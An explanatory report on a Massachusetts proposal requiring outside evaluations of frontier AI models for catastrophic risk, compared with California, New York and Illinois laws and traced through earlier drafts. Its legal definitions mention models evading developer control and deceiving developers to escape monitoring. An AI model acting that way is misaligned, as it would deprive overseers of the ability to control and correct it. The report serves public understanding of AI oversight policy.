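# The Massachusetts proposal for independent risk evaluations of frontier AI models

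## What was proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

The Massachusetts proposal for independent risk evaluations, part of a state economic development bill, would require the largest AI developers to hire outsiders at least once every 120 days to assess whether their most advanced models could contribute to a catastrophe. The state Senate approved the bill just after midnight on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). On 20 August, Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the proposal, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objects to it. Google sides with OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The House of Representatives passed its own version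 of the bill without this requirement, and in early December the two chambers were still negotiating and the proposal had not become law.

AI developers already test their own models for dangerous abilities, and some invite outsiders to help. No US state yet requires regular outside reviews of catastrophic risk, which is why Ryan calls the Massachusetts requirement a first. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt a company's work.

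The proposal is part of a wide-ranging Senate bill. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (MTF, 2026) counts $575 million of authorized spending and 360 policy sections in the bill, which would also allow duplexes on single-family lots and let towns bring back happy hour. Section 164, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, would add a chapter 93M to the General Laws, the state's permanent statutes. Much of the chapter concerns disclosure. Developers would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the attorney general, and not retaliate against employees who raise concerns. The outside evaluations would add to these duties and rely on the same definitions.

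### Which models and which companies

*Senate No. 3178* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) defines a series of nested terms, the broadest of which is *foundation model*. This is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude meet this definition, but a chess program does not, no matter how much computing power its makers use.

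A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. For example, a model that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Without that rule, a company could stay under the threshold by stopping the first run early and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

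Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, but it lets a company work out before training starts whether the law will apply. Because methods improve, a model just under the threshold may be more capable than an older one well over it. It is also somewhat unclear how the definition treats distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. The definition has no express rule for the computing that went into the stronger model, so a distilled model could inherit a good deal of ability and still fall below 10^26. Under Chapter 93M, the attorney general would recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account how early and how easily a company can tell that they cover it, but could not change them alone.

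A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, and that has itself used, or intends to use, computing on that scale. On the natural reading, the last condition excludes a start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and adds a little training of its own, because the start-up did not itself use the 10^26 operations.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, has annual gross revenue above $500 million. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Only large frontier developers would have to undergo the yearly audits and outside evaluations. Revenue from any business counts, so a frontier developer with $40 million in sales qualifies as large if its parent earns billions from advertising. An independent developer that has raised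 $5 billion from investors but sells nothing would not qualify, because investment is not revenue. It would still have to publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control that injures someone.

The Senate's thresholds did not change during the July debate. The definitions were in section 106 of the 16 July print. Amendment 471, whose text is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the audit and the evaluation. It defined only one new term, "covered employee", and changed no threshold. The text as passed is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment S.3228* (2026). MTF's summary of the passed bill gives the same $500 million in annual gross revenue, and Ryan gives the same casualty and damage thresholds as the July print.

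### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A *catastrophic risk* must be foreseeable and material, and must arise from a developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. Such a risk can exist before anyone is harmed. The definition covers development and storage because a model can be dangerous before it has any customers, for instance if a thief copies its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds.

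The risk must be that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Either outcome has to arise from a single incident. Fifty people who each come to grief separately, over a year of conversations with a chatbot, do not make a catastrophe in this sense. The incident must also involve a frontier model that does one of the following:

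- gives someone expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that anyone can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, so availability from a rival company's chatbot does not qualify. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion seems to add little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. Under a separate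 section, property may be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data can plausibly count. A fall in the value of shares does not count, so a model that reduced a company's market value by $3 billion and did no other damage would be outside the definition.

Suppose a model coaches a man with no scientific training through making a biological weapon, correcting his mistakes as he goes, and he releases it in a railway station, where 60 people fall seriously ill. This is a single incident with more than 50 serious injuries, in which the model gave expert-level help with a weapon. The first exclusion does not apply, because the coaching responded to his particular mistakes and nothing substantially similar is publicly available. The risk of such an attack therefore counts as catastrophic, and a developer whose tests show that its model can coach people this way may well have a catastrophic risk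 long before any attack. If the model had only recited a passage from a published textbook, the exclusion would apply and the risk would not count as catastrophic.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a payments company. Gang members choose the target, read each result and approve each next step, and the attack destroys $2 billion worth of data, twice the threshold. Because humans supervised the model throughout, this was not an unsupervised cyberattack, and because the model did what its users wanted, it did not evade anyone's control. On the plain wording, then, this is not a catastrophic risk. It probably would be one if the gang had typed a single instruction and left the model to run for a week. This distinction is defensible, since in the first version there are human criminals to prosecute and the model is closer to a tool. But the victims lose the same $2 billion either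 way, and the definition makes no such distinction for weapons, where assisting a human is enough.

### Compliance audit and independent evaluation

The Senate's text includes two kinds of outside check, and much of the dispute over it concerns the difference between them. Both start from documents the developer writes. A *frontier AI framework* is the developer's set of procedures for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, which a large developer would have to publish and follow. A *risk report* is the developer's own assessment of how dangerous its current models are, which it would renew at least every 180 days.

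In a yearly *compliance audit*, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and made the disclosures that chapter 93M requires. In an *independent evaluation*, outsiders assess how dangerous the models are, regardless of what the framework contains.

The distinction matters because developers write their own frameworks. A framework has to cover eleven subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Suppose a company's framework provides for one test of biological risk, a quiz of 200 multiple-choice questions, and treats any score below 90% as safe. Its newest model scores 84%. The company publishes the framework and the result on time, sends the attorney general every summary that is due, and releases the model. An auditor would find that the company had substantially complied.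 An evaluator might watch the model help novices with practical problems that the quiz didn't cover, and conclude that the danger is far greater than the company believes. Both would be right, because the company fully followed its framework but the framework was weak.

Conversely, a company with a very strict framework might skip a required test on a model that turns out to be harmless. The auditor would report a material deviation, and the evaluator would report a low risk.

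An auditor has limited power over a weak framework. If the framework omits one of the eleven subjects, or describes one without the required detail, that is a failure to comply, and the auditor can recommend better procedures for ensuring compliance. But the auditor does not judge whether a 90% pass mark makes sense. Under Massachusetts Legislature amendment 471, the evaluator, not the auditor, checks the risk report. The evaluator must judge the rigor of the developer's method and state any disagreement with the developer's claims, including the overall level of risk.

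According to Ryan, Donnie Fowler, who heads US state policy at OpenAI, compares the yearly audit Illinois now requires to a car inspection, in which someone checks the brake lights and wipers. He compares the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. Fowler was complaining about the burden, but his comparison works about equally well as an argument for the evaluations, since checking the brake lights and wipers would not reveal a dangerous fault in the engine.

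### How the Senate's text could become law

Both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature, the House and the Senate, must pass the same text. The House passed its economic development bill, H.5576, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. The Senate then replaced everything after the enacting clause, the formal words that open a statute, with its own text, which included the AI act. The House rejected that substitute on 30 July and the Senate insisted on it, according to the official history in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). Each chamber then appointed three members to a conference committee to negotiate one text from the two. The result is usually a new bill with a new number. In 2016, after the Senate had replaced the text of a House jobs bill in the same way, the committee produced the Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 4569*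 (2016).

If both chambers pass the committee's text, it goes to Governor Maura Healey, whose own version of the bill had no AI safeguards. According to MAPC's *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary (S.3228)* (2026), the governor can veto single sections because this is a money bill, so the AI act could fail even if the rest became law. Formal sessions used to stop at the end of July. Healy (2026) reports in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new rules allow them after that date for bills in conference, and the committee has until the legislative session ends on 5 January 2027. Mendelsohn (2026) points out in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that an unfinished bill does not carry over, so supporters would have to file it again and start over.

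## September 2025 to July 2026: the laws of California, New York and Illinois

Most of the definitions in the Massachusetts proposal match almost word for word those in three laws that other states enacted in the ten months before the Senate's vote. These were, in order, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. All three also impose fines on a large developer that does not follow its own published framework, but only the Illinois law requires developers to have an outsider check whether they do.

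The table shows New York's act as the legislature amended it in 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same | Same |
| What large developers must publish | A frontier AI framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report |
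| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly compliance audit, from 2028 |

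### California: SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced it, had tried before with SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk, and made them hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a panel of experts for recommendations, and their June 2025 report dealt with transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

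SB 53 kept the transparency requirements but dropped the prohibitions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the bill sets no standard for what developers disclose. They must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risk, so a company that does little could in principle comply by disclosing that.

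Once a company has published a framework, though, breaking it can cost up to $1 million. A framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk, so a developer that promises more outside testing takes on more legal risk. If a company promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for whether it can help with biological weapons, and then skips a test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, while a rival that promised no outside tests and ran none has not.

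For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, SB 53 did require an outside check. The committee's earlier *SB 53* (2025), dated 16 July, describes an amendment requiring large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. These were compliance audits rather than independent evaluations, and they would not have started until 2030. The committee wanted to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

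By 5 September, lawmakers had removed the audit requirement. The committee's September analysis lists this among several changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made developers' assessments of models in internal use confidential.

Removing the audit requirement was a concession to opponents, but there is no public account of which opponents wanted it removed, or whether they worried most about cost, secrecy or a shortage of competent auditors. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details,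 and his staff said they could not explain individual edits. The committee's September analysis reproduces much of a letter from three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, but the bill no longer required audits by then. The groups objected to other provisions, including quarterly reports to the state, the rules for whistleblowers, and fines of $1 million for what might be paperwork errors.

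The trade groups also argued, in a point that applies equally to Massachusetts, that a law about catastrophic risk should cover developers based on their models rather than their revenue, since a small company can build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's expert panel had cautioned against thresholds based on company size for much the same reason. The Assembly committee answered that a revenue threshold puts the heavier duties on companies with the resources to carry them.

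Another late change narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The July draft covered any theft of model weights, but the final law covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out to the San Francisco Public Press that a thief who fully controls a model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called such a theft a "huge, huge red flag". Their objection seems right. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights, the law would not require the company to report the theft until someone was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful.

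The San Francisco Public Press also calculated that a maximum penalty of $1 million for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 a life. The comparison is a little unfair, because the penalty is for failing to publish, report or follow the framework, not for the deaths. But the maximum is small for the companies concerned. The newspaper counted five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), with a combined market value of nearly $5.7 trillion.

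Even that count is open to dispute. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found only two companies over the threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Its paper *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) relies on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Five is probably more accurate. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to guess, and Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, described the bill as governing systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

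### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists the governor's announcement under 19 December.

The act that passed in June was tougher than SB 53 in several ways. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have had to report events that increased the risk of serious harm even if nobody had been hurt yet, and state officials could have read most of what a company had blacked out of its safety plan.

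The amendments removed most of this. The amended text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53. The new article uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects. The penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and theft of model weights now counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

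New York dropped its proposed audit requirement even earlier. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but an amendment removed this well before the final negotiations. CSIS attributes the removal to fierce opposition. Under the final act, as in California, a developer only has to disclose how much it involved outside evaluators.

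The amended act still sets a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. If engineers discover at 9 a.m. on 1 March that a model has escaped their control and injured someone, the developer must report it to New York by 9 a.m. on 4 March and to California by 16 March. If the model still threatens lives, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

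New York also created a permanent regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act. Large developers will pay for the office in proportional shares and must file a statement of ownership and contacts every two years. The department can write regulations, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Those might give the state more information, but they would be much weaker than a power to send evaluators into a company.

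### Illinois: SB 315

Some sources date the Illinois law to May 2026, when the legislature passed it, and others to July, when the governor signed it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House on 27 May by 110 to 0. The bill had officially passed both houses on 29 May, when its sponsor withdrew a motion to reconsider the House vote. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to both Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois who photographed the signing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July, which is almost certainly a slip.

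The Illinois bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes its definitions and most of its duties from the California and New York laws. The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as in New York, according to the enrolled text (the version sent to the governor), although CSIS gives it as 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to have it audited start a year later.

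The auditor's task is to check compliance with section 10 of the act, and the contents of that section define what the audit covers. A large developer complies if it

- has published a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, follows it, and reviews it at least once a year;
- publishes any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
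- sends the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally;
- makes no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
- explains what it has blacked out of published documents, and why.

Incident reports and whistleblower protections come under other sections, so the auditor does not have to check either directly. But a framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor who finds that staff ignored those procedures would have to report it.

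The audit comes closest to judging danger when it checks compliance with the ban on false statements. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, and its own test results show the opposite, the auditor has found a violation of section 10. If the tests were poor and missed the problem, the announcement may still be lawful, because the act excuses statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. An auditor could ask whether the grounds were reasonable, but the section does not require the auditor to run better tests.

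The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance procedures. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority. For example, if a framework gives a safety officer the power to delay a release, the auditor would check whether the officer could actually use it, which is hard to learn from published documents. In the report, the auditor must also explain the method used, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

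Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read these on its premises and forbid notes or copies. It also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year still has some reason to be lenient.

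Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access to the report also get a redacted copy. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to hold some.

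Illinois lawmakers did not share California's worry that too few auditors existed. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work, and that "we were comfortable keeping it in the bill". He may well be right about this audit, because checking whether a company followed its written procedures is close to what accounting firms already do. It is much less clear that they could judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which the act does not require.

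### In what sense Massachusetts would be first

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Massachusetts would be the first to require independent evaluations if the Senate's text became law. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require outside checks, but CSIS says the bill is not close to final approval and might lose the requirement, as SB 53 did.

Virginia has gone only as far as a 2026 study of independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards and vouch for those that pass. In principle, this verification is closer to an evaluation than the Illinois audit is, because the verifier examines the system itself. But the study does not require developers to give anyone access, so it does not affect the Massachusetts claim.

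The European Union is the more serious precedent, and because of it Massachusetts can be called the "first US state" but not simply the "first". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and lets them do this themselves. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, goes further. According to CSIS, signatories commit to using external evaluators unless a model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe enough, or they cannot find adequate experts. The first exception could excuse many releases, since new models often differ only modestly from their predecessors. Companies complained that even this went beyond the AI Act, while the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The EU's threshold for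 these duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Massachusetts evaluations would be compulsory for every large frontier developer.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI approached the states

Anthropic supported SB 53 while most of the industry opposed it. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also wrote that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and many competitors already did, so supporting it required fairly little of Anthropic. The company also stood to gain from a law, since by its own argument developers might otherwise cut back their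 safety programs to compete.

In 2025, Anthropic was asking for disclosure. The model law it offered to legislators around that time was one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks CSIS compared. It later backed stricter bills. In Illinois, according to Rewind 93.5, lawmakers amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others about who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. By August 2026, Anthropic was supporting the Massachusetts evaluations, which go well beyond anything in SB 53.

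OpenAI began by trying to limit how many sets of rules it would face. In a letter to Newsom about SB 53, it argued that a company that complied with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state law too, the San Francisco Public Press reported. California accepted part of this idea. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate federal rules, but not international ones, that a developer may follow instead. Illinois has a similar but stricter provision, which requires the federal rules to include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

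Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, later urged states to copy one another's laws, an approach he called "reverse federalism". If enough large states passed matching laws, they would create something close to a national standard without Congress, which is usually expected to set one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom had already called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the US AI market. For a company that sells the same model everywhere, three matching laws are much easier to comply with than three different ones.

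OpenAI had supported SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill with a liability shield protecting developers from some lawsuits over harm their models cause. In May 2026 it dropped its support for the shield and backed SB 315, which has no such shield. Private citizens cannot sue over violations of SB 315 itself, but the Illinois General Assembly left all rights and remedies under existing law in place, so an injured person could still sue on ordinary grounds such as negligence.

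Backing SB 315 fit Lehane's strategy, since most of the act repeats what California and New York had already passed. It also meant accepting a yearly audit that neither of those states requires. In July, Massachusetts senators voted for an audit much like the Illinois one.

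## January 2025 to July 2026: how the Massachusetts bill changed

Between January 2025 and the Senate debate in July 2026, Massachusetts lawmakers added an outside check on AI developers to the proposal, removed it, added two stronger checks, and removed those too. The table shows the main versions before the debate.

| | S.37, January 2025 | S.2630, October 2025 | H.5527 and House amendment 166, June and July 2026 | S.3178, 16 July 2026 |
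|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Anyone who spends over $100 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
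| Outside check | Yearly investigation of compliance | None | Yearly compliance audit, and independent evaluation at least every 180 days | None, only a study of audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as S.2630 | Same as S.2630 |
| Is theft of model weights an incident? | Yes, if it raises the risk of serious harm | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes | Yes |

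### S.37: shutdown switches and a ban

Senator Barry Finegold filed S.37 on 17 January 2025, a few months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in California. The bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), had the same main elements as SB 1047: a shutdown capability, a ban on dangerous releases and a yearly check by an outside party.

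Before training a model above the threshold, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly stop the training, the model and every copy or modified version under its control. Finegold's summary for the Massachusetts Legislature calls this a "killswitch". The requirement would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The developer would also have had to write down when it would use the switch, taking into account the harm a sudden stop could do, for instance to a power company that depended on the model.

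S.37 would have banned developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers could still have trained and tested such a model, but not used it for anything else. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the attorney general would have considered, among other things, how its safety protocol compared with those of companies training models of similar size.

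The yearly outside check in S.37 went further than the compliance audits in later laws because of the ban. A "third-party investigator" would have checked whether the developer complied with the section containing the ban, and so would have had to consider whether the developer's models were too dangerous to release. Once lawmakers dropped the ban, an auditor checking compliance would no longer have had to consider this.

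S.37 also had rules for operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, including companies that rent out computing power. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's work. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties. The state could have used these records to find a developer that had not come forward.

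None of the later versions gave the state comparable power over a dangerous model. In July 2026, Andrew Doris, policy director at the Secure AI Project, told the Boston public broadcaster GBH that some government official should be able to block unsafe behavior, and that no state bill at the time gave an official that power. S.37 had come close, since the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to enforce the ban.

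### S.2630: a law close to California's

A complete redraft of S.37 was ready on 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. The committee on advanced information technology, the internet and cybersecurity reported it as S.2630 on 16 October. It kept the old title, but most of its AI chapter followed SB 53. The redraft would require large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, issue a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general. It would also let employees report problems through "the hotline described in this section", but the section describes no hotline, so the phrase looks like a leftover from copying.

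S.2630 dropped the shutdown switch, the ban, the cluster rules and the outside investigator. It also narrowed whistleblower protection. S.37 had covered employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. S.2630 covered only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed a problem outside that job might have had no protection.

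S.2630 kept S.37's proposed fund for grants to AI companies and researchers. It also added a plan for MassCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would try to place within its public universities.

### The June draft and House amendment 166

Outside checks returned in June 2026, when a joint legislative committee put an AI chapter in its draft of the economic development bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5527* built on S.2630 and added risk reports, a yearly compliance audit and independent evaluations at least every 180 days. It was the first of these drafts to make the audit and the evaluation separate duties.

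The draft also changed which companies would count as large. A developer would qualify if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue from AI, or if they had spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year. The spending test would have covered a start-up with no sales once its yearly research spending passed $1 billion. The Senate's text still leaves out such a company. A parent company's advertising revenue would no longer have counted toward the revenue test.

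On 6 July, the House Committee on Ways and Means, which controls spending bills, released a new draft, H.5562. The draft dropped the AI safety language, according to the State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). Representative Mark Cusack of Braintree tried to restore the chapter through the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which Representative Francisco Paulino co-sponsored. The amendment repeated the June text so closely that it kept an unfinished deadline in square brackets.

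Amendment 166 would have started audits and evaluations on 1 July 2027 or 90 days after a company first qualified as large, whichever was later. The attorney general would have had a year from the law's effective date to publish standards for evaluators. The office would also have explored a licensing system and, if lawmakers provided the money, arranged public or pooled funding so that evaluators did not depend on the companies they examined.

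Two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), opposed the amendment in a letter of 7 July. CCIA and SIIA (2026) wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits, since auditors had no widely recognized certificates, licenses or oversight bodies. They had objected to the June draft in nearly the same words, and they wanted Massachusetts to begin with a study, as Virginia had.

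Their concern about standards has some merit, and it applies even more to the evaluations, which the letter does not discuss separately. If the bill had taken effect in August 2026, the attorney general's standards for evaluators would not have been due until August 2027, a month after the evaluation requirement began. But the letter also warned about the burden on small businesses and start-ups, few if any of which have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on research. It said audits would start in January 2027, six months earlier than in the amendment.

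The amendment did not make it into the bill, but the public record does not show how it failed. *House Passes $561 Million Economic-Development Measure* (Larson, 2026), an article for the business group Associated Industries of Massachusetts, reports that the House had nearly 700 proposed amendments. The House handles this many by combining proposals into a few large packages. The Massachusetts Legislature lists roll calls on five consolidated amendments on 8 July and no separate vote on amendment 166. Cusack may have withdrawn it, or House leaders may have left it out of the packages.

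The House then passed the bill without the AI chapter, by 148 votes to 2. That margin is poor evidence of what representatives think about AI rules, because the bill's history shows no separate roll call on them. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026) singled out a controversy over a housing section that would let towns give tenants the first chance to buy their building.

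### S.3178: what developers would have to disclose

On 16 July, the Senate Committee on Ways and Means proposed its own text, S.3178. It restored most of the disclosure rules but left out the risk reports, the audit and the evaluations. The result was somewhat stricter than SB 53. In the version that the Massachusetts Legislature printed that day, a large frontier developer's framework must describe in detail how the company handles:

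- following national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- assessing whether its models can automate AI research, and what risks that would add;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
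- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry all this out;
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight.

The new text covers the automation of AI research, which S.2630 did not. If a model can do much of the work of improving its successors, its developer's abilities may grow faster than its safety tests, and the danger can begin before any customer has access. The clause on third parties adds much less because, as in California, it appears to require only that the company describe what it does.

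A developer must review its framework at least once a year. S.2630 also required it to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The July print, S.3178, requires publication "not less than 30 days after" the change, which sets a minimum wait and no deadline. This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. Read literally, the bill would forbid a company that weakened its framework on 1 May from announcing the change before 31 May, and would let it wait until the following year.

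A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product description, covering the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. Giving outsiders access mainly for testing does not count as a release, so a company can have them test the model before the report is due.

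Every three months, a large developer must send the attorney general a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. If a company finished a model in January, used it to write code and run experiments, and released it in September, the transparency report would not appear until September, but the attorney general would receive summaries of any internal assessments during the spring and summer. These summaries are confidential. Under S.2630, a developer could choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the attorney general, but S.3178 requires the attorney general to agree to it.

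Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The deadlines match California's, but the bill counts more events as incidents. Theft or accidental release of model weights counts even if nobody is hurt. So does a loss of control that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if it shows such an increase and happens outside a test designed to provoke this behavior.

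The public would learn much less about incidents, and later. Incident reports would be exempt from public records requests, although the attorney general could share them with legislators, the governor and other agencies. The attorney general would have to publish anonymized totals each year, with the first due by 1 January 2029.

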